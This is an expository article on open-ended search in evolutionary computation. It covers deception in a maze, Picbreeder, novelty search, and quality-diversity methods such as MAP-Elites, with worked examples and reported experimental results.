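# Open-ended search guided by novelty and interestingness instead of a fixed objective

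## Search, evaluators and the case against fixed objectives

Open-ended search is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a program keeps producing new things without a fixed target. These may be pictures, robot controllers, computer programs, practice tasks for a learning system or, lately, whole research papers. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, which can stop once it finds the shortest route or the lowest error, an open-ended search has no set stopping point. It keeps whatever is new, diverse, learnable or interesting by some measure, and builds further things from that. The idea developed in evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions by variation and selection, and its advocates point out that natural evolution produced flight and the human brain without aiming at either. People disagree about whether a program can make real discoveries this way, and much of the disagreement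 goes back to a website for breeding pictures.

### The common loop

All these systems run the same loop. A generator makes candidates, usually by altering earlier ones. For example, it might change a few numbers in a neural network or have a language model rewrite a program. An evaluator, which can be a formula, a simulator, a person or another model, then scores each candidate, and the scores determine which candidates the search keeps. Those go into an archive, from which the generator takes its next parents. Classical evolutionary algorithms have nearly the same parts. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes them as a repeated cycle of evaluation, selection and mutation. However, these algorithms usually store only the current population, so older candidates are lost.

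Open-ended search differs from classical search in its evaluator. A classical algorithm scores every candidate against a top-level objective, which is a single target fixed before the run, such as the lowest possible drag for a wing. Without that objective, the evaluator has to score something else, for instance how much a candidate differs from everything in the archive, or how much a person likes it.

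A local check tests only one candidate, task or claim, and can show that it has failed. People can use such checks without knowing exactly what they are looking for. Someone searching for interesting programs can run each one and discard those that crash, and someone searching for theorems can pass every proof to a proof checker. These results are checkable, meaning that a procedure decides them without relying on the opinion of the system that produced the candidate.

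The phrase "search without objectives" blurs the difference between dropping only the top-level objective and dropping the local checks as well. Without a top-level objective, we no longer know where the search is going. If we also drop the local checks, we can only learn that a candidate is bad from an evaluator's preferences. This second step gives up far more, and the best-known argument against objectives supports only the first.

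### Deception in a small maze

That argument starts from a problem called deception, which is easiest to see in a maze. In the maze below, a robot starts at S and moves one square at a time. E is the exit and each # is a wall.

```
. . . . . . . .
. # # # # # # .
. . S . . . # E
```

A candidate here is a list of moves. The evaluator scores it by the straight-line distance from the robot's final square to the exit, and lower is better. At S the distance is 5. Three moves east reduce it to 2, but a wall then blocks the corridor. The route to the exit takes 13 moves: two west, two up, seven east and two down. Along this route the distance first rises to about 7.3 in the top left corner. It doesn't fall below 5 until the seventh move, or below the dead end's score of 2 until the twelfth.

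So a search that keeps its best-scoring lists fills up with robots standing in the dead end. Whenever variation produces a robot that has moved a few squares west, the search discards it. In this situation, called deception, candidates that score better on the objective lead the search away from the solution. The robot in the top left corner has the worst score in the maze, but it is also a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two resemble each other.

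Measuring distance along the corridors would easily fix this, but computing that distance requires a map, which would already show the route. Woolley and Stanley make this point about evolutionary algorithms in general: designing a score that leads reliably to the goal is much like knowing the stepping stones in advance. They were interested in not scoring distance to the goal at all. Novelty search, for example, rewards a robot only for ending up somewhere new.

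### The argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the lesson of the maze to invention, science and culture. They argue that an ambitious goal is many steps away, and that the steps leading to it rarely resemble it. Any measure of progress towards the goal in practice measures resemblance to it, so the steps needed first score poorly. A reader's review of the book gives the computer as an example. Someone who thought of computation a thousand years ago and set out to build a machine for it would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, yet the first computers needed them.

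A better optimiser does not help, because it follows the same misleading score more efficiently. Slides from a 2019 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, call the objective function in such cases a "false compass". Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting stepping stones for their own sake, following what is interesting, and accepting not knowing where it will lead.

The thesis concerns ambitious goals. When a goal is only a step or two away, resemblance to it may be a good guide. The thesis also depends on the empirical premise that useful steps *rarely* resemble their destination, and the vacuum tube example shows only that they sometimes don't.

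The book also claims that mechanical metrics cannot capture great achievement, which doesn't follow from its argument about deception. In the maze, whether the robot stands on E is an adequate measure of achievement. Distance to E fails only as a guide along the way. One can therefore accept the whole argument about deception and still want to keep the final test.

### Picbreeder

The main example in the case against fixed objectives is Picbreeder, a site that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened to the public in August 2007. Visitors saw 15 small images, clicked on the ones they liked, and got 15 mutated offspring of those images. After some rounds, they could publish a favourite. Anyone else could then branch it, meaning they could continue evolving it from that point while the original stayed in the archive.

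Each image is generated by a small network of mathematical functions called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the brightness (and, for colour images, the hue and saturation) at that point. Because it chains together functions such as sines and Gaussians, it easily produces regular patterns. A sine gives repetition, and a single Gaussian can give left-right symmetry. NEAT, the algorithm that evolves the networks, changes their connection weights and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so images begin as plain gradients and blobs and can gain structure over generations.

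By August 2010 the Picbreeder site held over 7,500 published images, and users had branched 88.1% of them from earlier images (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but the average image had some 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. By building on earlier images, people with no plan reached recognisable faces, insects, cars and planets through a series of short sessions.

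Images on the site evolved by odd routes. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how Stanley, playing with the site in 2007, saw an alien turn into a race car. The site's most famous picture, a skull, emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so the people who picked them could not have been looking for a skull.

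Individual users sometimes had something in mind, but the site had no top-level objective. It also had no local check to show that a picture had failed, other than nobody caring for it. For pictures that is arguably all one can ask, since a picture is interesting if people find it so.

### Breeding towards a known picture

Woolley and Stanley took six images that Picbreeder users had found and made each one the target of an automated search. The search used the site's own software and the same kind of network, but a formula replaced the human. The formula scored each candidate by comparing its pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with the target's. The population was 150 images, ten times the site's 15, and each run lasted up to 30,000 generations. Each target got 20 runs, and a run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75 out of 1.

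| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections in the new network | Connections in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

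The design rules out the usual excuse for failure, that NEAT and these networks are unable to make a skull, because they had already made one on Picbreeder. The search also had plenty of attempts. A full run bred 4.5 million images, compared with roughly 1,100 in the Skull's own line of descent. The second figure understates how much searching Picbreeder's users did, because it leaves out the many lineages that went elsewhere, but even the whole site's 140,000 or so generations come to only about 2.1 million images.

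To test whether the formula was simply bad at comparing pictures, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the right network structure for the Simple image and left only five weights to tune. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. They also argue that a better formula would do worse, because the original Eye looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven of its twelve generations, and an accurate measure of likeness would have been even more likely to reject those ancestors.

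This is persuasive evidence that likeness to a target image is a poor guide for search. It is weaker evidence against objectives in general, because the search gained a target at the same time as a pixel formula replaced human judgment. A person, unlike the formula, can notice that a blob has become symmetrical and value that. Users who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular image often found it frustrating, which suggests that a target does harm even when a human is choosing, but Woolley and Stanley, who report this, ran no controlled comparison.

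Picbreeder is no good at producing a picture that somebody names in advance. It found the Skull because it was free to find anything, whereas the experiment required the targeted search to reach a specified image. Woolley and Stanley accept this and draw the radical conclusion that a search should be judged by whether it keeps finding interesting things, not by whether it can reach the same result twice, which natural evolution never did. They may be right, but undirected search then does better partly because the criterion for success has changed.

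Later work showed that the Skull can be reached as an objective. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network of fixed structure to produce the image, and it did so precisely. They used ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The 2011 failure was therefore specific to one kind of evolutionary search guided by likeness to the target image.

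However, the two networks differed greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues found that the trained network split single concepts into disconnected, tangled pieces, while changing a weight in the evolved one was much more likely to vary something meaningful. Woolley and Stanley had seen a cruder version of this in their successful runs, which produced networks with up to about four times as much structure as the originals. A well-organized skull network is more useful than a tangled one to a search that has to build on its own results, although Kumar and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Picbreeder's process is the superior way to train networks.

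In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the evolutionary version of the problem with quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions, each as good as possible among those of its kind. They report that it "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching images bred by users. They attribute this to candidates competing only with others like them, which lets an odd-looking image survive in its own niche long enough to have descendants. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of its users. They give the same overall account of the target experiments: evolution towards a single objective fails, added diversity helps, and gradient descent on a predefined network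 works well.

Gaier's result is some evidence against the stronger readings of Stanley and Lehman. The search still compared its images with the target, but it no longer discarded candidates for matching poorly. Perhaps the problem was always the discarding, and an objective does little harm to a search that also keeps a varied archive.

### The failures nobody lists

People remember the vacuum tube because it led to later inventions. Nobody records the curiosities that engineers pursued for their own sake without result, so a history of unplanned successes is weak evidence of how often such work succeeds. This is the obvious objection to Stanley and Lehman, and it is hard to answer for their historical examples.

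Picbreeder's records show plenty of waste. Most published images were never branched, and the site's statistics leave out abandoned sessions. Only 763 series reached the top-rated category, which required at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more, and the ten most prolific users published over half of them. Secretan and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.088) between how many generations lay behind an image and how highly people rated it, so the archive did not clearly improve with depth.

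Still, the good pictures depended on human choices, not just on the number of images produced. When Secretan and colleagues bred images from randomly chosen parents for similar numbers of generations, the ones they show resemble nothing in particular. Most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated. Ratings were informative, since top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but a site that had kept only its favourites would have lost most of the ancestors of its later favourites. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the search was wasteful, since many of the failures took little space to store and nobody could have known beforehand which to delete. It does not show how often unplanned search succeeds in fields where each attempt is expensive.

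### Two rival answers

*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that novelty search can become unfocused when the space of possible behaviours is large, spending most of its effort in regions that will never lead to anything promising. The search therefore needs a way to recognise which novel results are useful stepping stones. In Picbreeder, people made that judgement.

On one view, an open-ended search needs only an archive and an evaluator, human or machine, with a good enough sense of what is new and interesting. Picbreeder's results would then generalize, and discoveries would accumulate without any checkable objective.

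The rival answer is that Picbreeder worked because the only test of a picture is whether the evaluator likes it. A proof, a robot's gait or a claim about the world can be fascinating and still be wrong. On this view, a search in those domains can give up its top-level objective but must keep local checks that can show a candidate has failed, or its archive will fill with candidates that only look like discoveries.

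## Novelty search, which rewards only difference

Picbreeder relied on people to notice when a blob had become promising. Novelty search replaces them with a formula that scores each candidate only by how much its behaviour differs from the behaviour the search has already produced. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the method with an experiment on maze-running robots. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) added a walking robot and several tests of where the method fails.

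### The novelty score

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm needs only a new scoring rule and an archive to become novelty search. Each round goes as follows.

1. Run the candidate and reduce what it did to a behaviour descriptor, the measurements by which the search compares candidates. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it stands when time runs out.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors among the current population and the archive, and average the distances to them. This average is the novelty score.
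3. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
4. Breed new candidates from the highest-scoring members of the population.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and kept a population of 250. Their archive threshold adjusts itself: it drops by 5% when 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and rises by 20% when more than four candidates get in over the same stretch. The archive serves only as a memory here. Parents come from the current population, and an archived robot matters because later robots that end in the same place get a low score.

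The small maze with the dead end shows how this affects selection. With columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, the start is at (3, 1), the dead end at (6, 1) and the exit at (8, 1). In this example, six robots have finished their runs and k is 3.

| Endpoint | Robots there | Distance to exit | Distances to the three nearest other robots | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), on the way round | 1 | 7.07 | 2.24, 4.12, 5.10 | 3.82 |
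| (3, 1), the start | 1 | 5.00 | 2.00, 2.24, 3.00 | 2.41 |
| (5, 1) | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (6, 1), the dead end | 3 | 2.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.33 |

Ranking the robots by novelty exactly reverses their ranking by distance to the exit, so the robot that an objective-based search would discard first becomes the most likely parent. Its advantage is temporary, because once two more robots end on (1, 2), the score there falls to 0.75, while a robot that gets one square further would score 1.00.

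A seventh robot standing on the exit would score 2.00, less than the robot that never left the start. The formula does not take into account whether a robot has solved the maze.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why such a search need not wander forever. First, many different networks drive a robot into the same corner, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Second, NEAT, which evolves the networks here as it did on Picbreeder, enlarges them only gradually, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. After the search has found a few ways of running into walls, a robot can score well only by not running into them.

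### Two mazes, with and without an outer wall

Each robot in the experiments had six rangefinders for detecting walls and four sensors that together worked as a compass towards the goal. An evolved network turned these readings into steering and driving forces. Each run had 250,000 evaluations to produce a robot that finished within five units of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT with identical settings. One scored robots by their final distance to the goal, one by the novelty of their final position, and one at random. They used two maps with dead ends near the goal. On the hard map, a robot had to move much further from the goal before it could get closer. A later test used the hard map with two walls removed, so that robots could leave the maze for the empty space around it.

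| Map | Solved, scoring distance to goal | Solved, scoring novelty | Solved, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, without enclosing wall | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | – |

On the medium map, novelty search was also about three times faster, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random. The novelty score used no richer information than the distance score, since both depend only on where the robot ends up.

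Lehman and Stanley designed these maps to be deceptive and compared novelty with one simple goal score. The experiment shows that ignoring a misleading score can help a great deal, but not how often real problems are this misleading. They warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". They also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his runs, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the goal score found more exact ones.

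The third row of the table is the most informative. Without the wall, success fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. With the wall in place, a robot can usually end somewhere new only by getting better at navigating. Without it, a robot can leave the maze and end somewhere new by veering a few degrees from an earlier robot's path, which takes no skill but earns just as much novelty score. The goal score did no better, so this result is no reason to return to it, but it does show how much novelty search's earlier success depended on the wall keeping robots where new endpoints were hard to reach.

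### Choosing the descriptor

More measurements do not necessarily make the search harder. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during its run, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as fast as before. They also tested coarser measurements by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Across 24 grids with 40 runs each, only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, four squares by four, the search took about three times as long as it did with exact positions.

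A third descriptor, which recorded only each robot's distance to the goal, seriously hurt performance. With it, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. In the small maze, the dead end is at distance 2 from the exit, and so is the top right corner, from which a robot can reach the exit in two moves. A coarse grid merges neighbouring places, but this descriptor merges the corner with the dead end, so a robot that has come almost all the way round gets no credit for reaching somewhere new.

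So the designer needs to know something about the problem. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the behaviour space as hand-designed and tailored to the task with prior knowledge. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticises the fact that the exploration, the diversity and the eventual reward all depend on what the practitioner believes. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose their descriptor in the belief that the robot's location matters and its route doesn't, which is correct when the task is to reach a place.

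### A robot learning to walk

The second experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* used a simulated two-legged robot with no torso and six movable axes. Its network received only two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective-based search rewarded the squared distance the robot covered in 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search used the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, as its descriptor. If the robot fell, the remaining samples repeated the position where it fell.

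Across 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average and those from objective-based search covered 2.88. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Novelty search was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04. It found a gait with a repeating leg swing in 80% of its runs. But over 40% of the objective-based runs settled on fewer than four steps, presumably because lunging forward and falling covers more ground than a first clumsy attempt at a swing.

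This descriptor nearly contains the objective, because a robot that walks further than all its predecessors also ends far from all of them and so scores well on novelty. That overlap can't fully explain the result, since the search that rewarded distance directly did worse. Novelty search probably gains its advantage early on, when it also rewards new ways of falling over and so keeps a swinging leg that a distance score would discard. Still, it succeeded partly because moving outwards was useful in this space. The same kind of score failed in the unenclosed maze, where moving outwards didn't help.

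For the walkers, novelty search produced networks about a third as large as those from the objective-based search, with 88 connections on average against 273. The medium maze had shown a similar gap, 25 against 67. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search reaches complex behaviour more efficiently. Run length could also explain the gap in the maze, since the objective-based runs lasted three times as long and NEAT keeps adding connections as it runs. That explanation is less convincing for the walkers, whose runs had no goal that would end them early.

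### Why it finds goals it never measures

As a general explanation of these results, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) assert in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. Regions of equal size then receive about equally many candidates, whatever those regions contain. This is roughly because candidates in crowded regions score lower than those in sparse regions and so become parents less often, which gradually evens out the crowding.

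This property is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. A program can only alter a network's genes, and the relation between genes and behaviour is complicated. Randomly altered networks tend to spin on the spot or drive into the nearest wall, which is why random selection did so badly in the mazes. On this account, novelty search lets a program sample behaviours evenly by altering only genes.

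Suppose novelty search spreads candidates evenly over a behaviour space of size V, and successful behaviours occupy a part of size v. Each candidate succeeds with probability v/V, so finding a solution takes V/v candidates on average. If the goal covers a hundredth of the maze floor, this average is 100 candidates once the search has spread out. If removing a wall makes the accessible area a thousand times larger, it rises to 100,000. An unbounded space has no uniform distribution, and if the robot cannot produce a successful behaviour, v is zero and spreading out does not help. Even coverage is therefore a good strategy when the behaviour space is small, bounded and contains the solution.

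Lehman and Stanley suggested a use that fits these conditions badly. Evolving a checkers player against a world-class opponent is difficult because every early candidate loses. They proposed rewarding players for losing in new ways, reasoning that the search would exhaust the ways of losing and eventually find a way to win. They did not test the idea. If the descriptor distinguishes whole games, there are far too many ways to lose for a search to exhaust, so the idea would need a descriptor that groups nearly all of them together but still separates the instructive ones.

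The uniform-sampling account describes where the search ends up, but an actual run may stop long before that. Novelty search solved the maze with the 400-number descriptor, even though uniform sampling of all possible sequences of 200 positions would almost never produce a usable path. Robots can trace only a small fraction of those sequences, since each position has to be close to the last, and the search found the goal well before it could have covered even that fraction. The order in which it reached new regions must have mattered, and a theory of its final distribution explains little about that order.

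Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that after novelty search has reached the edges of the space, selection continues to favour evolvable individuals, meaning parents whose offspring behave in many different ways. If so, novelty search builds up an ability to vary that uniform sampling would not.

Explanations of the archive's role differ. Lehman and Stanley introduced it to stop the search from going back over old ground. When they limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, so a complete record isn't necessary there. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that the original explanation is incomplete, since going back is often desirable and the archive can even make it possible. In their analysis of simple examples, a key effect of the archive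 is to offset exploration biases that arise because equal changes to a network do not produce equal changes in behaviour. This fits the uniform-sampling account well.

Covering the space evenly wastes effort when most of it is useless, and the usual remedies all add a criterion besides difference. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that dimensions unrelated to the task can also make novelty search perform poorly, and adds the objective back as a second score. Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion, which a candidate must meet to be kept but gets no reward for exceeding. In the unenclosed maze, for example, one could exclude robots that leave the maze from breeding.

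Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, brought back human judgement. A person picked promising robots from the screen and could run a short novelty search from them. This outperformed pure novelty search by a factor of three to four in the same deceptive mazes, which suggests that people recognise stepping stones that the novelty score does not distinguish from other new behaviours. However, the user could also run ordinary optimisation towards the goal, so some of the gain may not come from a human sense of what is interesting.

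### Whether novelty is itself an objective

The 2008 paper describes a search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". Critics reply that finding novel behaviors is itself an objective, since novelty search maximises a formula as any optimiser does.

Wiegand (2020) develops this objection in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*. He argues that novelty search looks aimless only to someone who watches single candidates, because the search improves the archive as a whole. It has two objectives, to cover the space so that no point lies far from an archived one, and to keep the archived points well apart. A search can converge, meaning that it makes no further progress on covering the space. He ran a simplified version on lists of five unbounded numbers, with 50 trials for each setting, and reports that every version with a population converged within 500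 generations.

Wiegand's experiment is weaker than his argument. By his own definition, an archive is well packed if even its closest points are far apart, but he estimates packing as half the distance between its two *farthest* points, which measures how wide the archive has become. He also measures differences between genotypes rather than behaviours, a distinction he considers unimportant to whether an objective exists.

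Lehman and Stanley answer that novelty is relative. A candidate's score depends on what else the search has produced, and nobody knows in advance how to reach an empty region, just as nobody knows in advance how to construct a solution. Doncieux and colleagues likewise note that the same individual gets different scores in different generations, so the landscape keeps changing. In the small maze, the score for square (1, 2) fell from 3.82 to 0.75 even though the robot there did nothing differently.

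I think this answer rebuts the charge that novelty is a top-level objective, but Wiegand is right that the search has a direction. Covering the space is a goal for the archive as a whole and does not specify a particular candidate to find.

The experimenter's purpose enters through the descriptor and the goal test instead. Someone who wants a robot to reach a certain place will compare robots by where they end up. Lehman and Stanley also check every robot against the goal to know when to stop, but the result doesn't affect which robots breed. In the maze task, it is possible to check exactly whether a robot has reached the exit, and only this test distinguishes the robot that did from thousands of others that also ended somewhere new.

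The simulator determines where a robot ends up, and no network can bypass its walls and physics, so in these experiments a high novelty score always means that a robot did something different. But the difference may not be worth having. Lehman and Stanley point out that in a maze the search can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing ever more complex networks whose robots stop at slightly different points on the floor. Each stopping point is new, but they admit that a human observer would find the result underwhelming.

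## Quality-diversity, which keeps the best of each kind

Novelty search gives two robots equal credit for stopping at the same new place, even if one walked there briskly and the other staggered. Shahrzad, Hodjat and colleagues (2019) review several ways of selecting for quality as well as novelty in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation*. For instance, a program can add the two scores together, or first select for novelty to build a varied pool and then improve its members. Their own method turns selection for novelty on and off during the search. They used it to look for the smallest network of comparisons that sorts any 20 numbers, and it found one with 91 comparisons, one fewer than the previous record.

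In that search, novelty serves a top-level objective. Quality-diversity search tries to find a good solution of every kind instead of a single best solution.

### Local competition

A search that ranks very different things on one scale has trouble keeping the best of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's comparison of such ranking to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers. If only speed counts, the bears crowd out every butterfly. Adding a score for novelty protects the first butterfly, but once there are many, a slightly faster one is neither new nor fast compared with bears, so the search may discard it.

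Lehman and Stanley's 2011 solution was novelty search with local competition. It gives each candidate one score for novelty, as before, and another for performance relative to its 15 nearest neighbours, so candidates compete only with similar ones.

However, the search still ranks these relative scores across the whole population. A butterfly that narrowly beats its neighbours can therefore lose to a bear that beats other bears by a wide margin. The novelty score also keeps shifting, as it does in plain novelty search. Mouret and Clune found the resulting behaviour hard to predict and proposed a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites.

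### MAP-Elites on a small grid

The user of MAP-Elites chooses a fitness function, which measures performance, and a behaviour descriptor with a few dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ranges produces a grid of cells, each of which can hold one solution. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Generate some random candidates, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two share a cell, keep the better one.
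2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its occupant.
3. Run this child and measure its performance and its descriptor.
4. Put the child in the cell that matches its own descriptor if that cell is empty or the child outperforms the occupant. Otherwise discard the child.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time or computing power runs out.

Unlike the archive in novelty search, the grid is also the population, so every stored solution can become a parent until a better one of its kind replaces it.

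Suppose we want fast robots of every height and weight. Random generation has filled three of nine cells, with these speeds in centimetres per second:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | – | – | 3 |
| Medium height | – | 4 | – |
| Short | 10 | – | – |

Four children follow.

| Parent | Child | Child's speed | Occupant's speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | Short, medium weight | 7 | – | Child fills the empty cell |
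| Tall, heavy | Medium height, medium weight | 6 | 4 | Child replaces the occupant |
| Medium height, medium weight | Short, light | 8 | 10 | Occupant stays |
| Short, medium weight | Tall, heavy | 5 | 3 | Child replaces the occupant |

The second child descended from the slowest robot in the grid, which a search for only the fastest robot would probably have discarded. The third child was faster than every stored robot except one, but the search discarded the child because that one robot was of the same kind. The fourth was slower than its parent, but the search kept it.

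Coverage is the share of cells that the search has filled, and here it rose from 3/9 to 4/9. The QD-score combines coverage with quality by adding up the performance of all the occupants:

QD-score = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₘ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the solutions in the m filled cells and f is the fitness function, scaled so that it is never negative. The QD-score rose from 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 to 10 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 28. The top speed stayed at 10 throughout, so someone watching only the best robot would have seen no progress.

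The QD-score is a sum, so cells where high speeds are easy to reach dominate it, and adding a very slow robot to an empty cell can raise it as much as a real improvement elsewhere. Mouret and Clune instead divide each robot's performance by the best performance any run has achieved in that cell, count cells the run left empty as zero, and average the results. They exclude cells that no run has filled, because a robot of that height and weight may be physically impossible.

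### Maps of networks and soft robots

Mouret and Clune first tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on every measure, including the performance of the best single network, which was all the conventional algorithm optimized for.

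The family trees of the stored networks suggest why. Most networks had a parent from a nearby region of the grid, but Mouret and Clune found that full lineages often crossed long distances. The best network of one kind had served as a stepping stone to the best of another, which a search confined to either region might not have found.

In their second test, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated soft creatures made from blocks of muscle, soft tissue and bone, and sorted them by body size and share of bone. One map ranged from a fast two-legged creature like a rabbit to a slow one like a turtle with a massive shell. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than the other methods, but its best creature was not significantly faster. In the cells that each method did fill, MAP-Elites also fell further short of the best known performance, probably because it had to spread the same number of trials over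 many more cells. Mouret and Clune present both tests as preliminary and caution against firm conclusions, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

The soft-robot maps also contained a narrow strip of unexpectedly fast creatures, all sheets one block thick. Mouret and Clune attribute their speed to a quirk of the simulator. Each sheet was faster than the competing designs in simulation, but a real one might not walk.

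### A robot with a missing leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested stored solutions on a real six-legged robot, using MAP-Elites to prepare it for damage nobody had specified in advance. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was walking speed. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

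One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the team thought this was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

When the real robot is damaged, it starts with the speeds that the simulator predicted for an intact one. It tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits:

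predicted speed = simulated speed + correction learned from the trials so far

If a gait that relies on the missing leg turns out to be slow, the predicted speeds of other gaits that use that leg fall too. The robot stops testing gaits when one it has tried is faster than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the adapted gaits with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds for the adapted gaits are medians.

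| Condition | Adapted gait (m/s) | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four damage conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials.

Cully and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in simulation to find out which mattered. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21, so most of the benefit came from the map. A similar trial-and-error procedure that adjusted the gait's 36 parameters directly, without a map, reached only 0.04.

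That last comparison does not separate the value of diversity from the value of two weeks' preparation, because the version without a map also had no simulated practice. A comparison with random sampling partly addresses this. Given 20 million simulated trials, MAP-Elites filled 12,968 cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, whereas random sampling filled 8,624 cells with gaits averaging 0.06. Altering stored gaits therefore produced a much better collection than random sampling did. Cully and colleagues did not test how well a robot would recover with a collection of equally fast but similar gaits.

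The approach fails when the map contains nothing suitable. In tests of a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage, the arm reached its target in every run for 12 of them. For the other two, it did so in only 60% and 80% of runs. The arm's descriptor recorded only where the gripper ended up, and the solutions for those two kinds of damage lay outside the map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method that also starts from a MAP-Elites map but learns a model of the damaged robot as it goes.

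Cully and colleagues did not look for a single best gait when building the map, but they scored every gait with the same speed formula they would have used to find one. MAP-Elites compared these scores only within cells. The physical trials then provided a second local check, which could show that a gait that scored well in simulation no longer worked.

### A classifier as the judge of quality

A simulator can measure speed but not whether a picture looks like a starfish, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an image classifier in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The classifier, a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs, gave each picture a confidence score for each of 1,000 classes. They gave MAP-Elites one cell per class and used the classifier's confidence in that class as the fitness. A new image replaced the current champion in any class where it scored higher.

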